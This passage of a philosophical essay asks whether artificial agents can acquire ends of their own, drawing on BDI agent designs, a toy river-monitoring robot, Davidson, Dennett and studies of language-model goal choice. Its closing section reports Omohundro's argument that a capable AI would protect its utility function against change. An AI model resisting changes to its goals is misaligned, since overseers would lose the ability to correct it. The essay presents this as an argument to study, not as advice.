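The four processes form, fill in, revise or carry out plans, and none of them adds a desire. The opportunity analyser comes closest to producing new ends, because it can propose options that are not means to anything the agent already intends. But Bratman and colleagues described these options as chances to satisfy desires or avoid threats, so the analyser must already have an account of what the agent wants and what would threaten it.

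The override is the hard part of the design. Bratman and colleagues imagined a robot called Rosie, whose job is to repair computer equipment. She goes to replace the tube in a faulty screen and finds that somebody has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is worthwhile here, because turning the contrast up is much cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another version, she finds that she could repair the old tube, spends a long time comparing repair with replacement, and chooses repair. Repair is slightly better, but she would have done better overall to replace the tube as planned and go on to her next job.

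Bratman and colleagues called an agent cautious if it reconsiders its plan when a conflicting option comes up, and bold if it doesn't. A designer can't make Rosie reconsider only when doing so will be worthwhile, because Rosie would have to know in advance how her deliberation would turn out, and then she might as well skip it and take the new option. The designer has to settle for a rule that works well overall, such as reconsidering whenever there might be a way to save an expensive tube.

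### The interpreter loop

The 1988 design didn't specify a working program. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) supplied a main loop and used air traffic control as an example. A control system may have orders to land flight QF001 at 19:00, land QF003 at 19:01, and get as many aircraft as possible onto the runway, and may be unable to do all three. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the system's beliefs are its information about the state of the world, its desires are its information about objectives and their priorities, and its intentions are its currently chosen course of action.

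The program repeats these steps:

1. An *option generator* reads a queue of events and returns a list of things the agent could do about them.
2. A *deliberator* selects some of these options.
3. The program adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a basic action now, the program executes it.
5. The program adds any new external events to the queue.
6. It drops desires and intentions that it has already achieved.
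7. It drops desires and intentions that have become impossible.

In the version that Rao and Georgeff recommended for practical use, options come from a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a precondition, and a body that lists actions and subgoals. This version simplifies the Procedural Reasoning System, an earlier program that Pollock's *Planning Agents* describes as the first BDI architecture to be implemented.

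The theory behind the loop comes partly from decision theory. Rao and Georgeff began with a decision tree with probabilities on its chance events and payoffs at the ends of its branches. They turned the probabilities into a representation of belief and the payoffs into one of desire, and used a rule such as maximising expected utility to select the paths the agent intends. The payoffs are therefore an input, as the values of worlds are in Jeffrey's theory.

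The logics built on this theory restrict which desires an agent can combine with its beliefs. Under Rao and Georgeff's strong realism condition, an agent desires to achieve only what it believes to be an option. In an earlier logic by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, an agent must prefer whatever it believes to be true, so an agent convinced that the river is dirty must in some sense prefer it dirty. Meyer and colleagues explain that this "preference" is really a desire already filtered by what the agent thinks realistic. Leask notes in *GROVE*, a thesis on how BDI agents revise their intentions, that Rao and Georgeff's alternative doesn't force an agent to adopt as a goal everything it believes inevitable. Such conditions can rule out combinations of beliefs and desires, but they don't produce desires.

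### How long to keep an intention

Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) describes three policies for keeping intentions. Under *blind* commitment, an agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. Under *single-minded* commitment, it also gives up an intention that it believes it can no longer achieve. Under *open-minded* commitment, it also gives up an intention when it no longer has the underlying goal.

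According to Leask, experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found that agents that abandoned impossible intentions at once usually did better than blindly committed ones. The most effective agents reconsidered only in response to certain kinds of change. Later experiments by Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge found that reconsidering is more useful when the world changes faster.

These policies apply only to intentions. In 1995 Rao and Georgeff wrote that an agent "has no direct control over its beliefs and desires", so it can't adopt a policy of keeping or dropping them. An open-minded agent responds when its desires change, but the policy doesn't change them.

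Rao and Georgeff's main application was OASIS, a system for managing arrivals that was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. It ran alongside the existing arrangements and received live radar data. OASIS had an agent for each arriving aircraft and others to put the aircraft in order, model the wind and check flight paths, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at a time. The sequencing agent worked out the best order and arrival times, then committed to them single-mindedly. It kept to the schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order, or that the next one could no longer meet its time. If the wind changed but all the aircraft could still land on time, it did not recalculate, as classical decision theory would have required.

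The aircraft agents could have reached the airport on time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but their plan library included only the paths that used the least fuel. The agents therefore saved fuel without having "save fuel" among their desires, because the people who wrote the library had left out the wasteful options. Finding a BDI agent's goals requires looking at its plans as well as its list of desires.

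### A robot on the river

Suppose the council gives the volunteers a small robot boat to monitor the river. We can write a toy version of its program in the style of AgentSpeak, a language Rao designed for BDI agents. An exclamation mark means a goal, and a plus sign means that a goal or belief has just been added. Each rule gives a trigger, then a condition after the colon, then what to do.

```
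!patrol.

r1  +!patrol : charged
      <- sample(bridge); sample(weir); go_home.
r2  +ammonia(Place, high) : true
      <- !trace(Place).
r3  +!trace(Place) : charged
      <- go_upstream(Place); sample(here); tell(council).
r4  +asked(Person, Task) : trusted(Person)
      <- !Task.
r5  +!photograph(Thing) : camera_works
      <- go_to(Thing); take_picture(Thing).
```

In the first cycle, the event queue contains only the initial goal of patrolling. The battery is charged, so the option generator returns r1. The deliberator selects r1 because it is the only option. The program adds the three steps of r1 to its intentions and carries out the first, taking a sample at the bridge. Two events then arrive. The sensor reports high ammonia levels, and the accountant, who is on the list of trusted people, sends a message asking for a photograph of the reeds. The patrol is unfinished and still possible,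 so the program drops no intentions.

In the second cycle, the option generator finds that r2 matches the ammonia reading and r4 matches the message. The deliberator accepts both. The programmer has ranked pollution above requests and requests above routine patrols, so the program suspends the patrol and begins with r2. The only step in r2 is to queue a new goal of tracing the ammonia from the bridge. Then the camera reports a fault, which makes a photograph impossible. Since the robot is single-minded, it drops the request. In the third cycle, r3 will send the robot upstream.

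A blindly committed robot would have kept its intention to photograph the reeds. An open-minded robot would also have dropped it if the accountant had cancelled the request.

The robot has acquired two goals since somebody switched it on, and has already lost one of them.

| Goal | How it entered | What set it off | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Initial goal | Switching the robot on | The programmer |
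| Trace the ammonia | Event-triggered rule | A sensor reading | The programmer, in r2 |
| Photograph the reeds | Message | The accountant's request | The accountant chose the task, and the programmer decided in r4 to let trusted people set tasks |

The programmer also wrote the steps inside each plan, the order of priority, and the test for whether a photograph is possible.

Leask gives the more sophisticated example of a rover on Mars that notices an interesting rock on its way to collect others. Leask describes the rover as adopting a new desire, to collect this rock. The rover then has to work out whether it can reach the rock and has room for it, and whether to leave another behind. But its designers sent it to collect rocks, so the new desire applies that task to one more rock. A rover without the task would have had no use for the rock.

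The tracing goal looks more like an exception. Nobody told the robot to trace ammonia from the bridge that morning, and the programmer may be surprised to find it heading upstream. An ammonia reading triggered the goal, and the program has no goal of keeping the river clean that tracing would serve.

This bears on the Humean claim that every new desire comes from an older one. When a woman sees a stranger's pain and wants to relieve it, a Humean can always suppose that she had a standing desire to do so. We can check the robot's program, and it contains a rule but no earlier goal, so a new goal does not have to come from an older goal in the same program. This doesn't help the Humean's opponents much, because they want the fact about the pain to be a *reason* for the new desire. The programmer could just as easily have written a rule that made the robot play music whenever it detected ammonia.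 The ammonia reading would then have produced the goal of playing music in the same way, without being a reason to play it.

The tracing goal isn't instrumental for the robot either, because the program doesn't represent anything further that tracing would achieve. The council wants the ammonia traced so that it can find the leak, but the code doesn't include that purpose. If the goal is a desire at all, it is a desire for tracing for its own sake. But if tracing is an ultimate end for the robot, the robot acquired that end much as Davidson came to want a melon when he saw one, and not through reasoning or choice.

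### What intentions change

Without a separate store of intentions, the robot would have to choose again after every sample. It might set off upstream, turn back for the reeds when the next message came, and run down its battery between the two. Intentions let it finish one task before starting another. The volunteers can plan around it, since once it has committed to sampling the weir, it will probably be there. It also spends less time computing, because it doesn't compare every possible action with every other.

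Intentions do all this by governing how the robot pursues its goals. Without them, it would pursue the same goals less efficiently. If we instead deleted the initial goal and the five rules, it would stay at its mooring. Adding intentions to the belief-desire model therefore doesn't explain where ultimate ends come from. Bratman's later idea of self-governing policies doesn't either, since a policy sets how much weight an agent gives the desires it already has. Some later architectures have motives or obligations that generate goals, but someone has to provide those too.

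For people, intentions may contribute more, by helping to cause new ultimate ends. When the surgeon Kate couldn't decide between two equally good careers, she had to settle on one, and the stability of her decision kept her in medical school long enough to come to love surgery. The accountant's standing plan to be at the river on Saturdays could have had the same effect, by bringing her back on wet mornings when she would rather have stayed in bed. The robot's intentions can't do this, because nothing in its program turns time spent at a place into a goal, however many mornings it spends at the weir.

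### Does the robot want anything?

Davidson discussed machines with ends in two essays from 1990, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". He saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't think, want and act, and he didn't think it mattered whether it was made of silicon or whether somebody had designed it. So the fact that a programmer wrote the robot's goals wouldn't by itself show that they aren't the robot's own, just as the fact that the accountant got some of her goals from her parents doesn't show that they aren't hers.

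Davidson's *Turing's Test* considers Alan Turing's proposal that we judge whether a machine thinks by exchanging typed messages with it. Davidson objected that the messages can't show what the machine means by its words, or whether it means anything. A programmer may have connected the words to each other in sensible ways while the machine has no connection to the things they stand for, in which case the programmer has supplied the meaning. To find out whether the machine means anything, we would have to see how it responds to things that we can observe too, and know something of its history. The history matters because a computer that produces "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range may never have learned anything from dogs.

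The river robot does better here than a machine that only exchanges messages, because we can see from the bank that it turns upstream when the ammonia rises. But a programmer fixed the link between the sensor and the word "ammonia", so the robot didn't learn what ammonia is from the river. Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls this line of argument fallacious, and accepts only that in some cases having a concept of a thing includes having a causal link with it. Davidson himself required the link only in the most basic cases, but ammonia is presumably one of those for a robot that monitors rivers.

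Davidson also objected to saying that a chess computer wants to win, and this objection would apply to the robot even if it had learned about ammonia for itself. He thought that wanting to win at chess requires understanding winning in general, which involves knowing what rules and games are, and that people do some things as ends in themselves. Wanting to win also competes with other desires, changes with experience, and fades after repeated frustration. An agent must therefore have many desires to have one. Until a system has much of the basic information that people have, we can say that it *represents* ends and strategies, but not that it has them.

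By this standard the robot doesn't want to trace the ammonia. It has no idea what a leak is, it never gets tired of searching without success, and its goal of patrolling competes with tracing only because a programmer ranked the two. Its goals are somebody else's ends, roughly as the items on a shopping list are the ends of whoever wrote it.

Daniel Dennett (1981) set a much lower standard in *True Believers*, which described three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume the thing will work as its designer intended, as we do when we rely on an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional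 stance predicts its behaviour reliably in many different circumstances.

By this standard, not everything has beliefs and desires. Saying that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there doesn't help us predict its behaviour, since we already knew it would stay put. A thermostat is a borderline case. We can say that it wants the room warmer, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to other equipment, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett imagined giving it eyes to spot people shivering, ears to hear complaints, facts about winters in Winnipeg, and the job of buying its own fuel. The more we add, the fewer other jobs the device could do without a redesign, and the more reasonable it is to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

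The robot comes somewhere between the two thermostats. A volunteer who has never seen the code can predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it wants to find the source of the ammonia. But the robot has only five rules, and anyone who reads r2 can predict the same behaviour without mentioning wants. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, holds that explaining behaviour by beliefs and wants is justified when it brings together cases that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signs, and we are unlikely to find one chemical process behind them all. The robot's trips upstream all come from r2 and r3, so explaining them by wants fails Bennett's test.

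Dennett denied that it matters whether a clever engineer could predict an agent's behavior without mentioning beliefs and desires. He imagined Martians who could predict the stock market by tracking every particle on Wall Street. If they didn't see that people were buying and selling shares, they would miss a real pattern, because a broker could place the same order in countless physically different ways with much the same effect. This is a good argument for attributing beliefs and desires to brokers. The robot's behavior also follows a real pattern, but that pattern is very small, and r2 describes it completely.

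Dennett's standard may well suit a more complicated machine, and it would be unreasonable to deny that a system with all of his thermostat's additions, and many more, had desires. But the standard doesn't give such a machine a different source of ends. His basic rule is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its purpose. For people, he starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and notes that mentioning one of these usually stops people asking "Why?", as it did for Hume's man who exercised. An artefact like the robot has whatever purpose its makers built it for, so even someone who takes the intentional stance has to start with what the makers wanted.

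The robot also doesn't have to want what its makers wanted. Suppose the council mends the leak, but some harmless ammonia still drains into the river from a farm. The accountant, who wants the river healthy, would lose interest in tracing it, while the robot would still head upstream whenever the reading was high. If we predict the robot's behavior from its wants, we will do better to say that it wants to trace ammonia than that it cares about the river.

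## Have designers built agents that adopt ends of their own?

The river robot traces ammonia because a programmer wrote a rule for it, and most engineers would be content with that. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, cites Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's classic definition of an intelligent agent as one that acts flexibly and autonomously "to meet its design objectives". But some researchers have built or specified agents that produce goals nobody gave them.

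For each design, we can ask what produces a new goal, what stays fixed in the process, and what kind of goal it is. The goal may be instrumental, merely triggered (like the goal of tracing ammonia), or an ultimate end that the agent did not have before.

### Goals that serve other goals

When the accountant asks the robot to photograph the reeds, it accepts because she is on the list of trusted people. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues proposed a stricter rule. As Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, summarise it, an agent adopts a goal or a norm only if it believes that this will serve goals it already has. We can rewrite the robot's rule about requests accordingly:

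```
r4  +asked(Person, Task) : goal(G) & helps(Task, G)
      <- !Task.
```

If the robot has the goal of keeping its battery charged and believes that the accountant recharges robots that do her favours, it takes the photograph. If it doesn't believe this, it ignores her.

The new rule makes the robot harder to exploit, since a stranger can no longer send it over the weir just by asking. But the rule can't give the robot a new ultimate end. Each goal the robot adopts must serve one it already has, so every adopted goal traces back to the original ones. Philosophers argue about whether the "desire-out, desire-in" principle is true of people, but a programmer built it into this robot.

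A careless programmer could still have the rule queue the photograph without recording that it was for the sake of the battery. If the council fits solar panels and deletes the battery goal before the robot reaches the reeds, the robot will take the photograph anyway, though doing so no longer serves another goal. Taking the photograph then has the form of an ultimate end, but it may not count as one, because the robot acquired it by losing track of why it had accepted the request.

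### Obligations that compete with desires

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) gave obligations their own component, alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. An obligation in their design can produce a goal that serves none of the agent's desires, much as people sometimes keep a promise without asking what they will get out of it. Castelfranchi's rule would not allow such a goal.

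Each component contains conditional rules. The program starts from what it observes and applies one rule at a time. A rule qualifies if its conditions hold and its conclusion doesn't contradict anything the program has already concluded. When several rules qualify, a fixed priority order among the components decides. Beliefs come first in any realistic agent, because otherwise it would engage in wishful thinking. That leaves six possible orders for the other components. Broersen and colleagues call an agent "social" if its obligations outrank its desires and "selfish" if its desires outrank its obligations.

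In one example, someone intends to go to a conference and wants to stay in a luxury hotel, but if she goes, she is obliged not to. We can work out what three kinds of agent would do in her position.

| Priority after beliefs | Rules that apply, in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Go to the conference, then avoid the luxury hotel | A modest hotel |
| Intentions, desires, obligations | Go to the conference, then choose the luxury hotel | The luxury hotel |
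| Obligations, desires, intentions | Choose the luxury hotel, then go to the conference | The luxury hotel |

The last row is surprising because this agent is social and its obligations outrank everything except its beliefs. But the obligation applies only to someone going to the conference, and the program has already chosen the hotel by the time it adds the conference. Broersen and colleagues knew that conditional obligations cause this kind of trouble, and their full design builds several complete sets of conclusions before selecting one.

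The resulting goals are triggered ends. Someone supplies the rules and the order at the start, and the calculation changes neither. So a social agent can't become selfish or decide that the rule about hotels is a bad one.

In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) objected that BDI designs fix an agent's desires and intentions in advance and independently of each other. They instead derived both from rankings of acceptable outcomes. In their example, Alice's first choice is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home. When she learns that John is away, her goal is still to visit him, but she intends to visit her parents. The same happens if John is at home but a court order forbids him visitors. Beliefs and norms therefore change what Alice sets out to do, but the ranking is an input, and the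 theory doesn't explain why she prefers visiting John to watching a film.

### Drives and thresholds

Other designers have tried to build agents whose goals come from within. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno reserved the word "autonomous" for agents that generate their own goals from motivations. In Timothy Norman and Derek Long's version, a motivation produces a goal only once its strength crosses a threshold.

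Suppose we give the river robot a curiosity level that starts at 0, rises by 2 with each patrol of familiar water, and drops back to 0 when the robot explores somewhere new. With a threshold of 7, the robot acquires the goal of exploring the millstream after the fourth patrol, when the level reaches 8. Nobody asked it to go there, and nothing unusual on the river triggered the goal.

Whether this goal is instrumental depends on the code. If the program searches for ways to lower the robot's curiosity level, exploring the millstream is a means of lowering it. If crossing the threshold simply queues the goal, the goal is triggered, like the goal of tracing the ammonia. Either way, the drive and the threshold stay as the programmer set them. The robot also loses interest in the millstream as soon as it has seen it, whereas the accountant cared more about the river the more she saw of it.

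Castelfranchi and Giovanni Pezzulo described goals as forming when an agent evaluates actual or imagined situations against its drives. Botelho and colleagues pointed out that a goal formed this way still depends on an earlier motivator, and they wanted to start with a program that had no motivators.

### An agent that works out its own goals

Their agent has three parts. The *executor* follows instructions without representing a goal. The *observer* watches what the executor does and infers a goal that would make sense of it. The *adopter* uses that goal to guide the agent's later actions.

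They tried this with three toy blocks, A, B and C, and a table with four positions. The executor's instructions were to stack A on B and B on C, anywhere on the table. It did so from all 120 possible starting arrangements, though not always efficiently. The observer then looked for facts that were true at the end of every run but not throughout.

If the stack ends up in position 1, C is in position 1 and positions 2, 3 and 4 are empty. If the next stack ends up in position 2, the observer can rule out "C is in position 1" and "position 2 is empty", but not "position 3 is empty" or "position 4 is empty", which were true both times. After runs that end in each of the four positions, only three facts are left: A is on B, B is on C, and nothing is on A. The observer concluded that the agent's goal was to make all three true.

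Botelho and colleagues admitted that the third may not be a real goal, since nothing can be on A once the blocks are in a stack. They suggested experiments that might separate true goals from facts that merely accompany them, but had not carried them out. They also made the observer's job easier by telling it when each run had finished and by assuming that every run succeeded.

For the adopter, they gave a planning algorithm the inferred goals and the observer's learned descriptions of the agent's actions. The planner stacked the blocks more efficiently than the executor had.

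Of these designs, this one comes closest to giving an agent a new ultimate end. If we deleted the executor's instructions, the planner would keep stacking blocks, and the program represents no further purpose for the stack. However, the goal is a fairly exact copy of what a programmer had told the executor to do.

It need not have been an exact copy. Suppose every run had happened to end with C in position 1. The observer would have counted "C is in position 1" as part of the goal, and the planner would have moved an otherwise correct stack across the table to satisfy it. No programmer intended that, and the executor's instructions didn't require it. This end would have come entirely from the agent's interpretation of itself, but only because the agent had mistaken a coincidence for part of its goal.

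People can make the same mistake. The accountant might see from her diary that she has spent nearly every Saturday for five years at the river, and conclude that she must love it. She could be right, and if she then plans her weekends around the river, she is doing something like what the adopter does. But each of those Saturdays also began in the car park behind the library, and she doesn't love the car park. To tell the two apart, she has to think about what each is like, and the observer cannot do that.

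Botelho and colleagues said that it didn't matter for their purposes whether the agent really had goals, as long as it could see itself as having them. They called its understanding of its goals "cold", meaning that the agent has the information but feels nothing.

### Rewards and practice

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more of it. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto distinguished what a designer wants an agent to achieve from what earns the agent a reward, and searched for the rewards that best served the designer's aim.

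In one of their simulations, the agent was meant to eat as much as possible, but the boxes in its world contained food only in the second half of its life. The best reward functions they found rewarded the agent for opening boxes as well as for eating, so it learned to open them while they were still empty and already knew how when the food appeared.

The designer treats opening boxes as a means, but it is as close to an ultimate end as anything the agent has, since the agent gets the reward whether or not there is food inside. This is a little like the case of the surgeon Kate, who had one reason for choosing surgery and another for pursuing it. But Kate chose surgery herself, whereas the agent receives these rewards from its first move and later learns how to get them.

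An *autotelic* agent sets its own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) describe designs that generate goals based on learning progress and reward the agent for approaching them. Suppose the river robot records how often it succeeds at three manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Success last week | Success this week | Progress |
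|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring at the jetty | 96% | 97% | 1 point |
| Turning in a strong current | 30% | 52% | 22 points |
| Towing a tyre | 2% | 2% | None |

The agent practises turning, because it has little left to learn from mooring and towing is still too hard. By June it will be practising something else, and the programmer may not be able to predict what. A more ambitious version could also invent manoeuvres that aren't on the list.

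The reward for progress is fixed, and it works rather like Kate's maieutic end as a teenager, which was to find *something* to do. Any manoeuvre can earn the reward as long as the robot is getting better at it. But Kate went on loving surgery after she had found it, and presumably after she had stopped improving. The robot drops each goal once it has mastered it, so the goal was only a means to making progress.

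### What do language models choose to do?

Rewarding an agent for progress doesn't separate the interesting things it could learn from the uninteresting ones. Some designers therefore ask a large language model to suggest goals, expecting it to have learned from human writing what people find interesting. Molinaro and colleagues tested this idea by comparing five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game.

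On each turn, a player chose one of six potions, picked ingredients in order, and learned whether the recipe was right. Some potions needed two ingredients and others needed four, and some recipes helped with others. After a short practice, everyone had 144 turns on which they could attempt any potion. They then took a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the rest. The people got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort they made to learn was largely for its own sake. Each model played a text version 50 times.

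The people gradually explored, learned more recipes, and differed considerably from one another. Most of the models either found one potion they could make and kept making it, or did surprisingly badly. Separate runs of the same model were very similar. Asking some of the models to reason step by step, or to answer as if they were students in the original study, helped only a little. The main comparison used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. Molinaro and colleagues also connected a later model, GPT-5.4, to an online version that matched the one people had played, and reached the same conclusions.

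Making the same potion 100 times makes sense for a player who wants to succeed on as many turns as possible, but not for one who wants to learn the recipes. The models may therefore have interpreted the game differently from people, rather than lacked something that people have. The players also chose only from options that somebody else had set, and few of the human players can have come to care about potions for their own sake.

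In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) required a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to set itself a task whenever the user didn't give it one. The model could read and write files, run code, and keep notes from one run to the next. Over several runs, it set itself the tasks of writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers.

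Nachkov and colleagues noted that these are common exercises in such models' training data. The agent didn't explore the files around it unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. When it forgot to record a finished task, it tended to set itself the same task in the next run. If a user asked for something more original, it did so, but it didn't write the request down and soon lost it.

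These are informal observations of one small model, and a larger model would probably choose more varied tasks. But Nachkov and colleagues also made a point that doesn't depend on size. They wrote that an agent's self-chosen goals always stay within limits set by its implementation or its prompt, even if the prompt is as vague as an instruction to maximise its long-term creative impact.

### Language models inside BDI agents

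Researchers who join language models to BDI programs have so far mostly used the models for purposes other than producing new goals. A language model might be a good source of goals, since it can generate ideas that no programmer thought of. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI or similar designs. In 81 of them, learning helped to represent beliefs or make plans. Only a few dealt with desires, and none used learning for option generation.

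Agiollo and Omicini thought this was partly because language models are unreliable and might propose irrelevant or impossible things. They suggested letting a model generate the options and having a logical program check them. In two systems from 2025 that they describe, people state goals in ordinary language and a model translates these into a form the BDI program can use. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a related arrangement in which the model updates the agent's beliefs and selects its intentions, while the BDI structure keeps the process orderly.

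In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) describes agents whose goals come from users, alerts or policies. The goals must pass "adoption filters", such as a feasibility check or a person's approval, before the agent commits to them. In his main example, an electric vehicle sends an alert that it is overheating, which gives the agent the goal of finding out why. A language model suggests a cause and proposes looking at temperature maps, running a simulation, and perhaps reducing the vehicle's power. Other components check each proposal against safety rules, and if a check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person.

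The model contributes a lot here, but it proposes only steps towards a goal that came from the alert. The filters check whether a goal is feasible and permitted, and they could do the same for a goal that the model had thought of itself. They could therefore reject a new ultimate end, but they can't supply one.

Researchers who simulate people also have to give their agents desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents whose goals, jobs and relationships come from a written backstory. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates how social ties affect people's decisions. Its agents have desires such as mastering technology or winning their family's recognition, and their social traits adjust these desires.

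*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) relies more on chance. Its simulator randomly draws a category of desire, then a destination in that category from the places the agent believes are open. If an agent normally chooses among three cafés with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and believes the first is closed, the other two rise to 60 and 40 per cent, keeping their 3:2 ratio. The belief changes which café the agent goes to, but the probability that it wants a café was set at the start.

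From time to time, the program that runs the backstory agents also prompts the language model to draw general conclusions from an agent's memories, including conclusions about its values. An agent that has spent several afternoons helping neighbours might conclude that it values being useful and plan accordingly. This process is closer to what Botelho and colleagues' observer does than to anything in the standard BDI loop, and it is open to the same mistakes as the observer.

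*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal vocabulary for describing what goes on in such agents. It lists questions that a description should be able to answer, including which process generated a desire, which beliefs motivated it, and what justifies it. These are nearly the same as asking for a causal explanation, a rationalising explanation and a justification of the accountant's love of the river. A record with separate spaces for the three answers would be useful, but somebody would still have to fill it in correctly, because a belief recorded as motivating a desire may not have motivated it.

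### Does the fixed part only move up a level?

The table sets the designs side by side.

| Design | What produces a new goal | What stays fixed | Kind of end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi's rule | A request that would serve an existing goal | The original goals and the rule | Instrumental |
| BOID | A rule whose condition comes true | The rules and their priority order | Triggered |
| Motivated agents | A drive that crosses its threshold | The drives and thresholds | Triggered, or instrumental if the agent aims to lower the drive |
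| Goal-discovering agents | A pattern in the agent's own past behaviour | The original instructions and the method of inference | Ultimate in form, but copied from the instructions or from an accident |
| Designed rewards | Learning what leads to reward | The reward and the method of learning | Instrumental, since the reward itself comes ready-made |
| Autotelic agents | Progress at some skill | The reward for progress | Instrumental |
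| Language models in BDI agents | Users, alerts, backstories or the model's proposals | The model's training, the prompt and the filters | Mostly assigned or instrumental |

In every row, the part that produces the new goals stays fixed. A designer can make that part changeable too. For example, a BOID agent could move its obligations above its desires whenever somebody reprimands it, but the rule about reprimands would stay fixed. One of Botelho's earlier designs went much further, growing all its own parts from a small starting program, which he and his co-author compared to a fertilised egg. Critics could still object that a person wrote the starting program.

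Any design probably has this limit, because a program that changes its goals does so by some procedure, and if it also rewrites that procedure, it needs another procedure to do so. But people are in the same position. The accountant never chose her dispositions to enjoy quiet mornings, get attached to places she knows well, and mind when fish die. To change one of them, she would have to rely on others. So having a fixed part doesn't show that an agent has no ends of its own.

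Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke thought it matters who made the fixed part. According to Botelho and colleagues, they held that a mechanism outsiders build into a program can only produce results that are arbitrary from the program's standpoint, whereas a living thing builds and maintains itself. Botelho and colleagues replied that living things don't create the physical forces that do the building. Froese and Ziemke could answer that an animal still has something at stake, because it dies if it stops maintaining itself. That may well explain why animals care about food, but it is less help in explaining why the accountant cares about the river, since the accountant would live just as long without it.

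The difference more likely lies in how the new end depends on the fixed part. The accountant's fondness for quiet mornings put her in a position to notice the kingfishers and the otter tracks, and she came to care about the river partly because of them. The fondness isn't a goal that the river serves, as a battery goal might be for the robot, or a rule that would have attached her to whatever she met on Saturdays. The BOID agent, the curious robot and the block-stacking program have no step at which anything about the new goal counts in its favour. The robot would have explored a drainage ditch as readily as the millstream, provided the ditch was new to it.

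People's ends also change the dispositions that produced them. Now that the accountant loves the river, she notices more when she is there, and she has lost some of her taste for the lunches that brought her to the group. The designs in the table mostly lack this feedback, but an engineer could add some of it. For instance, the robot's curiosity could rise more slowly on water where it had found something rare, so that it would stay there longer. This difference between people and programs seems to be one of degree.

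It is harder to tell whether language models adopt ends of their own. If we asked one to choose a project for the river, it might propose a fish pass at the weir and explain that the rare fish can't reach the gravel where they spawn. The other designs leave out this sort of consideration. But as Davidson argued about people, a reason can fit what an agent does without being the reason it did it. The model might have proposed a fish pass only because plans for rivers often include one, much as Nachkov and colleagues' agent kept writing calculators.

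We could test whether the fish were the model's reason for proposing the fish pass by telling it that they spawn *below* the weir. If it still proposes the pass, the fish were not its reason. If it drops the idea, they made a difference, and we should then check whether the prompt had already instructed it to look after the wildlife. If so, the fish pass would be another means to an end it was given.

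## Would an artificial agent keep the ends it was given?

The river robot follows five rules and can't alter any of them. Suppose a later model can rewrite its own program, and can predict what would happen if it did. Its makers have given it a utility function that scores each outcome by how well the robot monitors the river, and it could swap this function for any other. Most people who write about advanced AI think it wouldn't. Their argument treats a change of ends as one more option for means-end reasoning to assess. (To say that the robot prefers an option here means only that its calculations give that option a higher score.)

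### The case for goal preservation

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from 2008, argued that nearly every sufficiently powerful system would protect its utility function. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent ranks its options by how well it expects their results to score on its present utility function.
2. Changing that function is one of its options, and would affect everything it does afterwards.
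3. With a different function, it would usually do less to bring about results that score well on the present one.
4. So it will usually rank the change below leaving the function alone.

In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books takes an arsonist's suggestion, acquires the goal of burning books, and then works against its original goals.

The argument applies only to agents that have a utility function and can assess changes to themselves. Omohundro thought that capable systems would develop one. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and rivals can exploit it. A system that examined its own design would therefore remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising expected utility. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was more doubtful about a similar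 argument concerning inconsistent beliefs. He pointed out that an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit it may lose little by leaving some inconsistencies alone, and saves the effort of fixing them.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by giving a high score to futures in which the agent has a different one. Storing the function might take so many resources that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Or an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal this to its rivals, who would be less likely to attack an agent that retaliates even when retaliating harms it. Bostrom added that other people may care which goals an agent has, which could give it a reason to change them.

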